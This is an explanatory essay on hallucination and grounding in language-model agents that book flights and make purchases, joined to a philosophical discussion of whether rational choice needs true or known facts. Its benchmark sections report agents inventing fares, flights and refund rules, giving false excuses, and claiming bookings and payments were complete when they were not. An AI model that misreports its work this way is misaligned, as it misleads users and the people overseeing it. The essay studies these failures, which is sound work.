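# Hallucination and grounding in language-model agents that make decisions

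## How a language-model agent makes a choice and where invented facts enter

A language-model agent is a program in which a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, pursues a goal by calling other programs and acting on what they return. These other programs, such as a flight search, a hotel database, or a payment page, are its tools. An agent whose goal is to make a choice for someone, such as which flight to book or which headphones to buy, is a decision agent. It gathers information, compares options, and then recommends one or buys it.

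Consumers already use agents to research products, find deals and make purchases, according to CBS News' *United Airlines bans AI agents from booking flights on behalf of travelers* (2026). United banned them from booking flights, citing security risks and federal rules. But even a secure and lawful agent can hallucinate, because language models sometimes present content as fact when neither the information they received nor the world supports it. A person reading a chatbot's answer may catch the error. In *Agentic AI in the Wild*, a workshop description that lists travel booking among the tasks people now delegate, Chrysos, Li and colleagues argue that the danger grows when a model makes a sequence of decisions without continuous human oversight.

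Whether an agent's decisions must be based on accurate, checkable facts depends partly on where in the decision false facts enter.

### One choice, step by step

Suppose a user asks an agent for the cheapest direct flight on a given day. The search tool returns three fares, $300, $325 and $360, but the agent's written comparison also includes a $240 flight that no search returned. That flight is an invented option. The term also covers a real flight listed with a made-up price or other attribute.

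Agents typically run in a loop. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh and colleagues, 2026), a joint test by the AI safety institutes of Singapore and Korea, describes a common version in which the model reasons about what to do next, calls a tool, reads the result and reasons again, until it finishes or hits a resource limit. The request, the tool's replies and the model's own notes are all added to one running text. If that text includes a fare, for example, there is little to show whether the search returned it or the model wrote it.

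The agent first turns the request into something it can search for. At this point it can invent a fact about the user, such as that she has a bag to check or would not mind flying a day later.

Then it gathers options, often by working a website. Aghzal, Geva and colleagues (2026), in *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?*, gave a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a list of the actions available on each live web page and asked it to pick one. Of its 2,071 actions, 32.6% were not on the list. Most often the model reached for a Search or Find control that suited its plan but did not exist on the page. A bigger model can invent the option itself. Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, read through 131 conversations between a simulated customer and an airline agent. The benchmark had scored every one of them as a success, and an automatic grader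 had flagged every one for a breach of procedure. In one, Mistral-Large-3 came up with a flight, HAT385, and a price of $20, with no tool data behind either. (The models in that study date from 2025, so its error rates are a poor guide to current agents. The kinds of error are the useful part.)

The agent then needs the fare, departure time, baggage and refund terms for each option. In another Mistral conversation, a customer wanted to upgrade a real booking from basic economy to economy. The agent put the new fare at $200 without looking it up and told him the difference would be $69. He agreed, but the booking system priced the two flights at $340 and charged $209 to his gift card. In a different conversation, Kimi-K2-Thinking invented a 48-hour free cancellation window that appears nowhere in the airline's policy. An invented refund rule can change how the options rank, just as an invented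 price can, because a traveller with uncertain plans may well prefer a refundable $325 ticket to a non-refundable one at $300.

Because of how developers train and grade them, language models can produce a plausible value whether or not they have the real one, and a gap in a tool's reply is an obvious place for an invented value to appear. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues, 2026) tested this by forcing Gemini 2.5 Flash to call a tool and rigging the reply so that it never held a usable answer. In 14.1% of cases, the model either asserted a value that the reply could not support or declined with a false excuse, such as a policy that did not exist. The rate depended largely on the reply's status label. It was zero when the reply carried an error status and 45.3% when it carried a success status and a redacted value. An agent is therefore less likely to invent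 a fare when its flight search crashes than when the search reports success but leaves the fare field unreadable.

An agent can compare its options correctly and still make the wrong choice if one of them is invented. For example, if the lowest of four fares is an invented one at $240 and the next is a real one at $300, an agent that correctly ranks them by price will put the invented fare first.

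A booking system should reject a flight it does not have, so a made-up flight may fail at the booking step, but a made-up price can go undetected. The $209 upgrade went through because the agent's call to the booking system specified the cabin and payment method, and did not depend on the fare quoted to the customer.

The agent's last step is to report to the user, and it can report a booking that was never made. In one run by Baek and colleagues, an agent clicked the Pay button on a flight site, skipped the page snapshot that would have shown the result, and wrote that it could see a message confirming payment. The next snapshot still showed the payment form. The agent clicked something else, again without taking a snapshot, said it could see the reservation details, and told the user that the booking was complete. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) calls this "false success",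 a claim of completion that the state of the system contradicts. On AppWorld, a set of personal-app tasks in which a database records what happened, false success accounted for 75.8% of failures among the agent designs that explicitly signal when they have finished.

### Four mistakes that look alike

If the user ends up with the wrong flight, at least four different things could have happened. They are hard to tell apart from the outside, and people tend to blame hallucination for all of them.

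The agent may have hallucinated. The $240 flight had no source at all.

The agent may have used an outdated fact. Suppose the search used an hour-old copy of the fares, and the airline has since raised the $300 ticket to $340. The agent reported its source faithfully but was still wrong, because the cheapest flight now costs $325. A fresh search would correct this error but not an invented fare like the $240 flight, which was missing from the first search too. The two problems can occur together. When Sethi and colleagues had the tool return expired or unavailable values under a success label, 18.6% of the model's responses were dishonest by their definition.

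The agent may also have misread a good source. In one of the airline conversations, Kimi-K2-Thinking told a customer that a flight leaves at 5 PM when the tool had returned 23:00. In another, Mistral-Large-3 calculated a business-class fare of $1,197 per passenger and presented that as the total for a party of three, who would have owed $3,591. Strictly speaking, these wrong figures are hallucinations too, since nothing supports them, and Cao and colleagues class them with the fabrications. It is still useful to distinguish misreadings from inventions, because the right value is in the agent's input and anyone who checks the message against it can correct the error. An invented option has no right value to restore and has to be removed.

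Finally, the agent can make a bad choice even when all its facts are right, and fact-checking would not catch the mistake. For example, the user asks for the cheapest flight, and the agent has the three real, current fares but books the $325 flight because it leaves at a more convenient time.

### Grounded and accurate

Much of the argument about agents depends on the difference between grounded and accurate statements. A statement is grounded if someone can trace it to information the agent received from a tool, a document or the user, and accurate if it is true.

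A statement can be grounded in the conversation and still be inaccurate. In another of the Singapore and Korea runs, an agent reported that it had paid for a flight but could not find the itinerary, and it asked the user for the details. The user, played by a second language model, made up a confirmation number, flight numbers, times and a price of 750,000 won, and the agent continued its work using those details.

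A fare can also be accurate by luck without being grounded. Suppose the agent writes down $240 without searching, and an airline happens to be selling a direct seat for $240 that day. Nobody looking at the agent's records could distinguish this fare from a false one.

A hallucination in the full sense fails on both counts. The demand that an agent decide only on accurate, checkable facts, which may be called the grounding requirement, runs the two together, and authors differ on which they mean. Cao and colleagues opt for the traceable kind in the test they call data faithfulness. In simplified notation, an agent passes if at every step *t*

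data in the agent's messages at *t* ⊆ tool outputs received up to *t*

so that each price or time it states must already appear in something a tool returned. The hour-old $300 fare passes this test and the lucky $240 fails it. Checks of this sort need only the agent's records, which is why benchmarks such as MIRAGE-Bench can use them. Accuracy needs access to the world.

Conflicting sources complicate traceability. One caller in the airline simulation insisted that she was a Gold member. GPT-5 looked up her profile, which listed her as a regular member, but then transferred her to a human colleague with a summary that began "Gold member". The claim can be traced to the caller, but it fails the narrower test, which counts only tool outputs. The narrower test gives the better result here, because a rule that accepted any source would let an agent treat users' false claims as facts.

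### Why one error becomes several

*LLM-based Agents Suffer from Hallucinations* (Lin, Ning and colleagues, 2025), a survey, is the fullest attempt to classify these failures. It groups them by the part of the agent's work in which the error arises.

| Where it arises | What goes wrong | The survey's example |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | The plan looks plausible but is illogical or unsupported | A picnic plan with a 500-yuan limit on food and no step that adds up the cost |
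| Execution | The agent picks a tool that does not exist or does not fit, or fills in its inputs wrongly | A call to a Kyoto travel tool that the system does not have |
| Perception | The agent's account of what it observed departs from what was there | A chair to the right of a bookshelf, described as being to its left |
| Memory | The agent relies on stored information that is outdated, made up or muddled, or edits it wrongly | Today's 10 a.m. meeting, listed for tomorrow |
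| Communication | Agents working together pass on false or garbled information | A "code review" that turns into an "old review" as agents relay the request |

This covers much more than the definition of hallucination used so far, including outdated memories, misperceptions and bad choices. In another of the survey's examples, an agent recommends a restaurant called Spicy World for dinner with elderly relatives, which is a bad choice even if the agent describes the restaurant accurately. Sorting by component helps an engineer decide which part to repair, but it is less help in deciding whether a fact was good enough to act on. For example, the $240 flight belongs under perception if the agent garbled the search results, under memory if it took the fare from an old session, and under reasoning if it guessed the fare and then treated the guess as a premise. The transcript may look the same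 in all three cases. Lin and colleagues concede that locating the source of an agent's hallucination remains hard.

Their description of the agent's loop does make clear how an error travels. At step *t* the agent has a goal *g* and a belief state *b*ₜ, meaning its current picture of the situation. From these it forms a plan, *p*ₜ = Φ(*b*ₜ, *g*), and turns the plan into an action, *a*ₜ = *E*(*b*ₜ, *p*ₜ). The environment responds with an observation *o*ₜ₊₁ and some feedback *r*ₜ, the agent's stored memory becomes *m*ₜ₊₁, and the picture is updated:

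*b*ₜ₊₁ = *L*(*b*ₜ, *m*ₜ₊₁, *a*ₜ, *r*ₜ, *o*ₜ₊₁)

The agent uses its old picture to form the new one. If the $240 flight is in *b* when the agent gathers options, it will still be there when the agent compares, books and reports, unless an observation leads the agent to remove it.

Aghzal and colleagues found evidence inside a model that it carries values over from earlier actions. At steps where the model had originally chosen a valid page action, they scrambled its internal representation of the list of available actions. The choice changed only when that list was the sole source of the value. In about half of the valid steps, the agent had used the same value earlier and recovered it from its history of actions. This helps when the earlier value was right, but the agent could reuse a wrong value in the same way.

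Before telling the user that all was well, the agent with the phantom payment created two real calendar events, with flight numbers, times, a reservation number and the status "confirmed". Anyone who later opens that calendar will find what looks like separate evidence that the flights exist. It is less certain how often errors build on each other like this. Most research looks at a single turn of the loop, as Lin and colleagues acknowledge, so the case that errors accumulate rests more on the structure of the loop and on transcripts like this one than on measured rates.

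There are four competing views of what an agent's decisions should rest on. On the first, a rational choice requires true facts, so an agent that picks the $240 flight on false information has not chosen rationally, however well it compared the options. The second requires only that evidence, belief and aim fit together properly, so a rational choice can rest on a false belief. On the third, a calibrated guess is enough, and an agent may act on an unconfirmed fare if its confidence matches how often such guesses are right. The fourth, an engineering approach, relies on the surrounding software instead of the model to guarantee the facts, so that the agent can never book a flight that no search returned.

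## The case for making true facts a condition of rational choice

In *Towards Rationality in Language and Multimodal Agents*, Jiang, Xie and colleagues (2024) apply to language-model agents the view that a rational choice requires true facts. Drawing on research into human decision-making, they list four axioms for a rational agent: information grounding, logical consistency, invariance from irrelevant context, and orderability of preference. They call these axioms necessary but not sufficient for rationality.

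### The four axioms

Information grounding means that the agent bases its decisions on reality. The $240 flight breaks this axiom.

Logical consistency means that the agent does not contradict itself, draws conclusions that follow from its premises, and makes the same decision when the same problem is worded differently. An agent is inconsistent if it chooses the $300 flight for a user who wants "the cheapest direct flight" but the $325 flight for a user who wants "the lowest fare with no stops".

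Invariance from irrelevant context means that details with no bearing on the problem do not change the choice. If the user mentions that she is writing from a café, the agent should choose the same flight it would have chosen otherwise.

Orderability of preference means that the agent can rank its options and take the one with the best expected outcome. Language models have had trouble with this. Jiang and colleagues cite studies in which the order of the options in multiple-choice questions influenced models' answers. An agent with that weakness might book the $300 flight or the $325 one depending on which the search listed first.

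Grounding needs a separate axiom because an agent can satisfy the other three and still choose the $240 flight, as long as it lists that fare no matter how the user phrases her request, ignores the café, and ranks the fares correctly.

### True facts or traceable facts

Under the grounding axiom, an agent's decisions should be "grounded in physical and factual reality" and should use information the agent perceives from its sources. An irrational agent hallucinates, which Jiang and colleagues describe as producing false or misleading information without a basis in fact.

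The reference to reality suggests that the facts must be true, while the reference to perceived information suggests that they must be traceable to a source. If facts must be true, the agent that relied on the hour-old $300 fare decided irrationally. If they must be traceable, that agent did nothing wrong, and the irrational agent is the one that wrote down $240 without searching and happened to be right.

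If a rational choice requires true facts, rationality depends partly on luck. Suppose two agents run the same search on different airlines, and each finds a $300 flight and chooses it. If one airline raises its fare a second before the choice, one agent counts as rational and the other doesn't, though both did the same thing. Developers can't build an agent that always meets this requirement, and can only shorten the time between searching and booking.

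Requiring traceability gives a developer something to check, but an agent can meet the requirement with worthless sources. In Baek and colleagues' test, for example, an agent worked from booking details that a simulated user had made up.

In measuring grounding, Jiang and colleagues lean towards traceability. They report that researchers usually measure it by the level of hallucination, and the benchmarks they list include BEGIN, which evaluates attribution (whether a system's reply is supported by its source). They also cite a 2021 paper on automatic summaries called *Hallucinated but Factual!*. That title makes sense only if "hallucinated" means "unsupported" rather than "false", which is closer to how Jiang and colleagues use the word in the axiom.

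Jiang and colleagues also explain how to achieve grounding in terms of supplying sources. A model stores what it learned in training in a fixed set of parameters, which limits how much it can hold, and it often hallucinates when it is uncertain. They compare this to bounded rationality, the idea that people decide only as well as their limited memory and computing power allow. Retrieval extends the model's working memory by placing documents in its input. A tool such as a flight search returns data the model never held. Images and sound add information that text leaves out, and an agent that sees a web page as displayed gets denser information than one that reads only the page's code. These methods all give the agent sources it can trace its claims to, whether or not those sources are correct.

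Jiang and colleagues concede that such methods bring a model's output closer to what a rational agent would produce, as far as the user can see, but do not make the model itself more rational. Without the flight search, the same model goes back to guessing. Jiang and colleagues leave open whether developers can make the model itself more rational by training it on the improved outputs.

Training could only partly solve the problem for prices, because it can't teach a model the fare an airline will set tomorrow. It might teach the model to look up the fare and to leave the field blank when the search returns nothing. The concession also weakens the view less than it seems to, because Jiang and colleagues use "agent" broadly enough to include a whole system of models, databases and tools. A flight search can therefore make the agent more rational without changing the model.

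### Knowledge as the standard for action

Some philosophers defend a stricter condition that requires both truth and a proper basis. In *Knowledge and Action*, Hawthorne and Stanley (2008) argue that a person should treat a proposition as a reason for acting only if she knows it. Nobody can know something false, and a lucky guess is not knowledge even when it is true. By this standard, an agent may not use either the outdated $300 fare or the $240 fare that is right only by luck.

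Hawthorne and Stanley draw their evidence from the way people ordinarily criticise each other. Hannah follows a hunch about where a restaurant is and leads her friend Sarah down the wrong street. Sarah can fairly tell her that she shouldn't have gone that way, since she didn't know the restaurant was there. In another case, a buyer offers a woman one cent for her ticket in a 10,000-ticket lottery with a $5,000 prize. She reasons that the ticket will lose, so keeping it will bring her nothing and she should take the cent. Her reasoning is absurd, even though her premise is 99.99% likely to be true. According to Hawthorne and Stanley, the best explanation is that she does not know the ticket will lose.

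The example closest to a booking agent is a chef who tells an assistant to take a cake out of the oven if it is done. An assistant who takes it out without knowing whether it is done looks incompetent, even if it turns out to be done. People often give agents similar instructions, such as "book it if the fare drops below $250". An agent that books without checking the fare makes the same mistake, even if the fare turns out to be below $250. Requiring knowledge explains what is wrong with this lucky booking, while requiring only true facts cannot.

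The rule is about reasons, so someone can break it while doing the right thing. Suppose a buyer offers $5 for a lottery ticket with an expected return of $2. Selling is correct, but "it will lose" is a bad reason to sell. Similarly, an agent may book the best flight because of a refund policy it made up. Anyone who checks only the agent's bookings will miss this fault until it leads to a wrong one.

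Hawthorne and Stanley go on to claim that knowledge is enough as well as necessary, for any fact that matters to the choice. A choice depends on a proposition *p* when

best option if *p* is true ≠ best option if *p* is false

and in such a choice it is appropriate to treat *p* as a reason if and only if one knows that *p*. For a user who wants the cheapest flight, "the $300 fare is still available" is such a proposition, because if it is false she should take the $325 flight. The colour of the aircraft is not.

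Hawthorne and Stanley wrote about people, and their rule may not apply to software. They note that one can predict the behaviour of all sorts of mundane artefacts by ascribing beliefs and desires to them, but they decline to conclude that such artefacts have reasons for action. A developer or user can still adapt the rule as a standard for a booking agent, requiring it to act only on what a careful person with the same records would know. They can apply this standard without settling whether a language model knows things.

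### Accuracy as a part of human rationality

In psychology, *How to Think Rationally about World Problems* (Stanovich, 2018) divides human rationality into an instrumental part and an epistemic part. Instrumental rationality is acting to get what one most wants with the resources one has. Epistemic rationality is how well one's beliefs match the world. The two are connected because people who act on false beliefs tend not to reach their goals.

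Stanovich writes that for beliefs to be rational, "they must be true". Stanovich and Toplak (2023) repeat this condition in *Actively Open-Minded Thinking and Its Measurement*. They also describe a different approach that defines rationality by consistency and coherence, so a rational belief can be false.

Taken literally, the condition is too strong even for Stanovich's own purposes. He also writes that actions need beliefs "properly calibrated to the world", which is a weaker demand, since a well-calibrated forecaster who gives a 70% chance of rain has made no mistake if the day stays dry. The epistemic part of the rational-thinking test he helped develop checks for incoherent probabilities, overconfidence, neglect of base rates (how common something is), failure to look for evidence against a hypothesis, and judging evidence by whether it favours one's own side. A person could avoid all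 these faults and still believe something false because a normally reliable timetable had a misprint.

Other psychologists define epistemic rationality more loosely. *Epistemic values and the Big Five* defines it as the extent to which beliefs match the world "or our best available knowledge" of it. Under that definition, the traveller with the misprinted timetable could still be epistemically rational. Stanovich's work is good support for the claim that accuracy is what beliefs are for, and that people can be better or worse at pursuing it, but weaker support for the claim that every rational choice needs a true belief.

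### When knowing is not enough

Brown (2008), in *Subject-Sensitive Invariantism and the Knowledge Norm for Practical Reasoning*, argues that knowing a fact is neither sufficient nor necessary for properly relying on it. In her best-known case against sufficiency, a surgeon examines a patient in the morning and decides to remove the diseased left kidney. That afternoon, with the patient on the operating table, she stops to read the notes. A student asks a nurse whether the surgeon even knows which kidney it is. The nurse replies that of course she does, but she shouldn't operate before checking, given the consequences of removing the wrong one.

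Bets raise the same problem. Liz knows she was born in England, but she would be foolish to accept a bet that pays her £1 if she is right and takes her home if she is wrong. This is awkward for Hawthorne and Stanley, who favour a decision theory that assigns probability 1 to whatever a person knows. Losing her home then has probability zero, so the theory implies that she should accept the bet.

Hawthorne and Stanley reply that knowledge itself depends on the stakes. Liz knows where she was born until she has to bet her house on it, and the surgeon does not know which kidney to remove until she has checked. Brown objects that this does not help with small but lopsided bets, such as risking £3 to win a million-millionth of a penny, and Hawthorne and Stanley agree. They also reply that Liz would be right to take the bet but would reveal a bad habit, a readiness to gamble in similar cases where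 she only thinks she knows. Brown answers this well. If such cases could easily come about, Liz does not know where she was born. If they are remote, the habit is hardly a fault, because people who cross an apparently clear road also run a remote risk of disaster.

The philosopher Timothy Williamson proposes instead that a person with a lot at stake needs to know that she knows. Gao, in *Against the iterated knowledge account of high-stakes cases*, tests this on two travellers who must deliver an organ for transplant in Chicago. They overhear a passenger reading from his itinerary that a flight stops there, and they rely on this without checking. The itinerary is right, so on Williamson's account they used an appropriate premise and were merely imprudent. Gao argues that observers don't draw this distinction and think only that the travellers should have checked.

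Heil's (2024) repair in *How to act on what you know* seems the most promising. The knowledge rule covers what a person may rely on, but not what she should do in light of it. For that she needs a theory of decision that allows for human error. In Heil's proposal, the stakes can affect how a person relies on what she knows, so the surgeon can rely on her knowledge that it is the left kidney without treating a mistake as impossible.

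The surgeon case does little to undermine the claim that true facts are a condition of rational choice. It shows that knowledge is not always sufficient, but Jiang and colleagues never said that grounding was. Someone who holds only that knowledge is necessary can agree with the nurse. The case also supports more checking. For example, an agent that read the $300 fare a few minutes ago should look again before it makes a non-refundable payment.

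### Acting without knowing

The objections to necessity are more serious. Suppose a driver with no map or phone reaches a fork in the road and thinks it somewhat more likely that her restaurant is to the left. It is rational for her to turn left, even though she does not know that the restaurant is there. Schwarz, a critic of the knowledge rule, points out that such situations are constant, and that all anyone can reasonably do is weigh the evidence and choose an option with a good chance of success and little downside. *Partial Reliance* (Schulz 2022) describes a version due to Stephen Schiffer, in which someone takes an umbrella because she is 40% confident of rain. An agent deciding whether to book today or wait for a cheaper fare is in the same position. Nobody knows tomorrow's fare, so a rule against acting without that knowledge would leave the agent unable to decide.

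Hawthorne and Stanley reply that the driver does act on something she knows. She may know that the restaurant is more likely to be on the left, or that three of the five people she asked pointed that way. Either can be her reason, but "the restaurant is on the left" cannot. The distinction affects what people do. Someone who thinks rain is likely takes an umbrella on her walk, while someone who thinks it will rain cancels the walk. By the same rule, an agent may reason from "this fare rose in the last week before departure on eight of the past ten flights", provided a tool returned those figures, but not from "the fare will rise tomorrow".

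The reply works, but it concedes most of what a defender of calibrated guesses wants. The facts that must be true are now facts about the evidence, so an agent could enter a guessed $240 fare in its comparison if it marked the fare as a guess and knew how often its guesses were right. The rule then requires only that the agent know the odds, and critics object to that too. Someone rushing out of the door with an umbrella may have no time to work out the chance of rain. Hawthorne and Stanley say that she breaks the rule for an understandable reason. In the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge Norms*, the objection still stands in a different form: people may act properly on their degrees of confidence without knowing what those degrees are.

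In one of Brown's cases, the traveller's belief is both true and well supported. She checks the official website, sees a train at 12:20, and plans to catch it. Unknown to her, a hacker has replaced the current timetable with last season's, which happens to list a 12:20 train too. Most philosophers would say she does not know there is a train at 12:20, because her source was right by accident. Brown thinks the traveller was still right to rely on her belief. Hawthorne and Stanley would call this an excusable breach. Brown answers that there is nothing to excuse, since even someone who learned of the hacking would not tell the traveller she should have left earlier.

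Brown's position is the stronger one, at least for agents. An agent that read 12:20 on the official site did all that its user could ask. But the idea of an excuse is still useful because it separates blame from repair. A developer who finds the agent blameless still has to deal with the hacked timetable. And a reasonable belief does not always excuse. Hawthorne and Stanley imagine a woman who remarries five years after her husband goes missing in a war, reasonably assuming that he is dead. When he comes home, he can legitimately complain that she did not know. Brown concludes that the standard varies with the situation and can be lower or higher than knowledge. For a travel agent, that would mean a lower standard for suggesting a flight than for paying for one.

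Gao, in *Rational action without knowledge (and vice versa)*, challenges the demand for truth itself. Gao observes that scientists properly act on theories they believe to be false, because the theories are close enough for the purpose. An agent does much the same when it converts a fare from Korean won at yesterday's exchange rate and gets $300 instead of the true $301.40. A defender of the demand can answer that the agent should rely on the looser but true claim that the fare is about $300. That claim is enough to rank the flight ahead of one at $325, but not ahead of one at $301.

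## The case that a rational choice can rest on false beliefs

Most theories of human rationality do not require true beliefs. Under them, a choice is rational if the person's preferences and beliefs fit together, or if her beliefs fit her evidence, and she can meet both conditions while being wrong about the world. If the same standards apply to language-model agents, an agent that tries to book a nonexistent flight may still have chosen rationally, depending on how that flight came to be among the options it compared.

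### What decision theory requires

The best-known formal standard of rational choice comes from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who in 1944 set out conditions on a person's preferences among lotteries, meaning options whose outcomes have known probabilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) lists four. Completeness means she can compare any two options. Transitivity means that if she likes B at least as much as A, and C at least as much as B, she likes C at least as much as A. Continuity means that if B ranks between A and C, some gamble between A and C is as good to her as B. Independence means that mixing two options with the same chance of a third outcome does not reverse her ranking of them.

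Someone who meets all four conditions behaves as if she gave each outcome *O* a number *u*, its utility, and chose the lottery with the highest expected utility:

EU(*L*) = Σ *u*(*O*ₖ) · *p*ₖ

There is no room for false belief here, because the probabilities come with the lottery. In 1954 Leonard Savage extended the theory to ordinary decisions, where people have to supply the probabilities themselves. Savage treated an act as a list of outcomes, one for each way the world might be. Going for a walk without an umbrella, for instance, gives a pleasant walk if it stays dry and a miserable one if it rains. If a person's preferences among acts satisfy Savage's axioms, she prefers whichever act *f* has the higher value of

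*U*(*f*) = Σ *u*(*f*(*s*ᵢ)) · *P*(*s*ᵢ)

where *P*(*s*ᵢ) is her own degree of belief that the world is in state *s*ᵢ. Savage inferred these beliefs from her preferences. If she would rather stake a prize on heads than on tails, she must think heads more likely. The axioms make her beliefs obey the laws of probability, so she can't be 90% sure of rain and 60% sure of no rain, but nothing in them compares her beliefs with the weather.

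This leaves a lot open. Suppose an agent wants to pay as little as possible on average, and must choose between a real $300 fare and a $240 fare that it invented. If it tries for the $240 flight and the flight turns out not to exist, the cheaper seats will have sold in the meantime and it will have to pay $360. Where *p* is its degree of belief that the flight exists, the price it expects to pay by trying is

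240*p* + 360(1 − *p*)

which is less than $300 whenever *p* is more than ½. If the agent is 95% sure of the flight, it expects to pay $246 and should try. If it is only 1% sure, it expects to pay about $359 and should take the $300 seat. Both choices are rational by Savage's standard, and the confident agent would be irrational to settle for the $300 seat.

Defenders of transitivity often point out that people who violate it can lose money. Suppose someone likes B at least as much as A, and C at least as much as B, but strictly prefers A to C. She will swap A for B and B for C, then pay a little to swap C for A, and end up where she started with less money. The same argument doesn't show that an agent chasing a nonexistent fare is irrational, although the agent loses money too. The trader could have foreseen her loss just by thinking about her preferences, whereas the agent could only have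 found out that the fare didn't exist by looking.

Decision theory is still weak evidence that a rational choice can rest on a false belief, because it doesn't address which beliefs are reasonable. The encyclopedia calls it "a minimal account of rationality".

### How the axioms for agents compare

Jiang and colleagues drew on the work of the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman for their four axioms of agent rationality, including the one on information grounding. Tversky and Kahneman (1986), in *Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions*, name four main principles behind expected utility theory:

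- Cancellation: ignore any state of the world in which the options lead to the same outcome.
- Transitivity: rank options without going round in circles.
- Dominance: if one option is better in some state and at least as good in every other, choose it.
- Invariance: make the same choice however someone describes the problem.

They add comparability (the same as completeness) and continuity as technical assumptions. None of the six is about whether beliefs are true.

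| Axiom for agents | Closest human principle |
|---|---|
| Logical consistency | Invariance, for the demand that rewording a problem should not change the decision; the ban on self-contradiction comes from logic |
| Invariance from irrelevant context | Invariance, extended from new wording to added details |
| Orderability of preference | Transitivity and comparability |
| Information grounding | None |

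The grounding axiom does not come from this list, but it may have a source elsewhere, since Jiang and colleagues also cite two other works on decision-making.

Theorists have long disagreed about which conditions belong on the list. In a puzzle devised by the economist Maurice Allais, many people prefer a sure $2,400 to a lottery with a 33% chance of $2,500, a 66% chance of $2,400 and a 1% chance of nothing. Yet many of the same people prefer a 33% chance of $2,500 to a 34% chance of $2,400. This violates cancellation, because the first choice only adds a 66% chance of $2,400 to both options of the second. Some theorists responded by weakening cancellation, and others gave up transitivity. Their disagreement is about which preferences are consistent with each other, and it doesn't depend on whether anyone's beliefs are accurate.

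Tversky and Kahneman describe experiments in which people chose irrationally despite having accurate information, so fact-checking would not have helped them. In one, people chose between surgery and radiation for lung cancer. One group read that 90 of 100 surgery patients live through the post-operative period, and the other read that 10 of 100 die in it. Only 18% of the first group chose radiation, compared with 44% of the second, although both had the same statistics. In another experiment, 73% of participants chose a sure gain of $240 over a gamble, and also chose a 75% chance of losing $1,000 over a sure loss of $750. Together, these choices gave them a 25% chance of winning $240 and a 75% chance of losing $760. The two options they rejected would have given them a 25% chance of winning $250 and a 75% chance of losing $750, which is better whether they won or lost.

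That shows only that having the facts right is not enough for a rational choice. Showing that it is not necessary requires a case in which someone chooses rationally based on a false belief.

### Gin, petrol and three drugs

The classic case comes from Bernard Williams's *Internal and external reasons* (1981). A man who wants a gin and tonic believes that the liquid in front of him is gin, but it is petrol. Williams finds it natural to say that the man has no reason to mix it with tonic and drink it, although he thinks he has. But if he does drink it, his desire and belief explain his action just as they would if the liquid were gin. Williams concludes that the man acts rationally relative to his false belief.

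Whether the man's desire is mistaken depends on how one describes it. If he wants to drink what is in this bottle, his desire rests on a false belief. If he wants to drink gin, the desire is sound, and his mistake is to think that this bottle will satisfy it. The same goes for an agent that sets out to book the $240 flight. The aim of booking that flight rests on a falsehood, but the aim of finding the user the cheapest seat is sound. A developer would need to correct the agent's facts, but not its goal of finding the cheapest seat.

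Parfit (2001) argues in *Rationality and Reasons* that facts provide reasons, while the rationality of an act depends on beliefs. Someone who falsely believes that his hotel is on fire may be rational to jump into the canal, though he has no reason to. Conversely, if a dangerous treatment would save someone's life but he doesn't know it, he has most reason to take the treatment, even though taking it would be irrational.

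This makes rationality rather easy to achieve, since the belief about the fire might itself be absurd. *Which Reasons?* (Fogal and Worsnip, 2021) addresses the problem with two versions of the petrol case. In the first, a man orders a gin and tonic in a bar, and the drink he is served looks and smells right. In the second, the liquid is in a mechanic's garage and looks and smells like petrol, but the man believes it is gin anyway. Both men have the same false belief and do the same thing, but only the man in the garage is irrational, because the man in the bar could not have known that his drink was petrol.

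Parfit's later book *On What Matters* names the standards that apply here. *Not Knowing Everything That Matters*, in The Philosophers' Magazine, sets out his definitions for "wrong", and "ought" works the same way. What someone ought to do relative to the facts is what she ought to do if she knew everything relevant. Relative to the evidence, it is what she ought to do if she believed what the available evidence strongly supports and those beliefs were true. Relative to her beliefs, it is what she ought to do if her actual beliefs were true. Both men should put the glass down relative to the facts, and both should drink relative to their beliefs. Relative to the evidence, only the man in the bar should drink.

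*Objectivism and Prospectivism About Rightness* (Mason, 2013) quotes in full a separate argument for the evidence standard, by the philosopher Frank Jackson. Jill, a doctor, has three drugs for a patient with a minor skin complaint. Drug A will very probably relieve it without curing it. Of drugs B and C, one will cure him completely and the other will kill him, but Jill can't tell which is which. Clearly she ought to prescribe A, even though she knows it is not the best drug. If what she ought to do depended on the facts rather than her evidence, she ought to prescribe the cure instead.

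Simple numbers show why. If relief is worth 80, a cure 100 and death −10,000, then B and C each have an expected value of

½ · 100 + ½ · (−10,000) = −4,950

while A is worth nearly 80. Jill has no false beliefs, so her case doesn't show that a choice can rationally rest on one. It shows that the facts alone do not settle what someone should choose. An agent can find itself in her position. Suppose its notes contain two $280 fares, one from a search and one that it wrote itself, and it has lost track of which is which. It should book a confirmed $300 seat, even though a cheaper real one is in front of it.

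Fred Feldman disagrees, holding in a similar case that the doctor ought to prescribe whichever drug would in fact be best. Mason rejects that view but grants that the example can't refute it, because Feldman doesn't share the intuition. She also points out that people use "right" in more than one way. If Jill later learns that the cure was B, she may say that B would have been the right drug, and her patient may still say that she was right to prescribe A. A user who complains that the agent should have booked the $325 flight may likewise mean that it would have turned out better or that the agent decided badly, and only the second complaint is about the agent's rationality.

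### Coherence, evidence and the world

Some philosophers think even the evidence standard is too strict. John Broome holds that rationality is coherence, meaning that a person's beliefs do not contradict each other and that she intends to do what she believes her reasons require. On his view, the man in the garage is as rational as the man in the bar.

Fogal and Worsnip reply with an example about two brothers. Tom believes that he is Superman and that Superman can fly, but he has tried to fly several times and believes that he can't. Tim believes that he is Superman, that Superman can fly, and that he can fly too. Tim's beliefs are more coherent than Tom's but fit the evidence less well. Fogal and Worsnip conclude that there are two kinds of rationality, coherence and responsiveness to evidence, and that Tim is more rational than Tom in the first sense but less so in the second.

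Broome answers that ordinary English speakers never use "rational" in the evidence sense. But Fogal and Worsnip note that he uses it that way himself in making this argument, when he describes a false belief as not irrational because good though misleading evidence supports it. Ralph Wedgwood tries to merge the two kinds of rationality by treating every failure to follow the evidence as a form of incoherence. Fogal and Worsnip find this strained. Someone who in August 2020 was 95% sure that Biden would be president the following year may have overrated the evidence, but it would be odd to call her incoherent.

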